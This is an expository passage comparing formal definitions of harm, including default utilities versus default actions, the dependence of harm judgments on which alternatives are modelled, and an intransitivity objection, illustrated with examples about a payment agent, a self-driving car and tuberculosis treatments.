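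*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person counts as badly off. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level, and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The paper compares a story in which Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs with one in which he decides not to tip a waiter. The models are isomorphic and the utilities can be the same, but only the waiter, at least in the United States, could expect to receive anything. If the default utilities reflect this expectation, Batman harms the waiter but not Robin.

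The two kinds of default give different results for the wrong payment:

| Default | Did the operator harm the company? | Did the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility: the company keeps its money | yes | yes |
| Actions: the operator issues credentials, the agent doesn't make the payment | no | yes |
| Actions: the operator withholds credentials, the agent pays every invoice | yes | no |

The outcome is the same for both parties, so a default utility, which belongs to the outcome, can't separate them. An account based on default actions distinguishes the parties by what they did, and it holds that nobody does harm by taking the default action. Beckers and colleagues object to this feature. A doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe allergy has surely harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default.

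Their own definition also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that this was justified because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the modeller includes alerting him as an option, the manufacturer loses this defence.

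*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to use an AI system's behaviour to bound how much harm the system expects a decision to cause. Here too, someone must first choose a baseline decision for comparison.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, think such comparisons are the problem. In their example of three treatments for tuberculosis, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default would give a consistent ranking, though someone would have to choose the default. They prefer to define harm by expected utility, which needs no such comparison. But if only survival matters, expected utility can't distinguish a treatment that leaves some patients to die of their disease from one that kills the same number.
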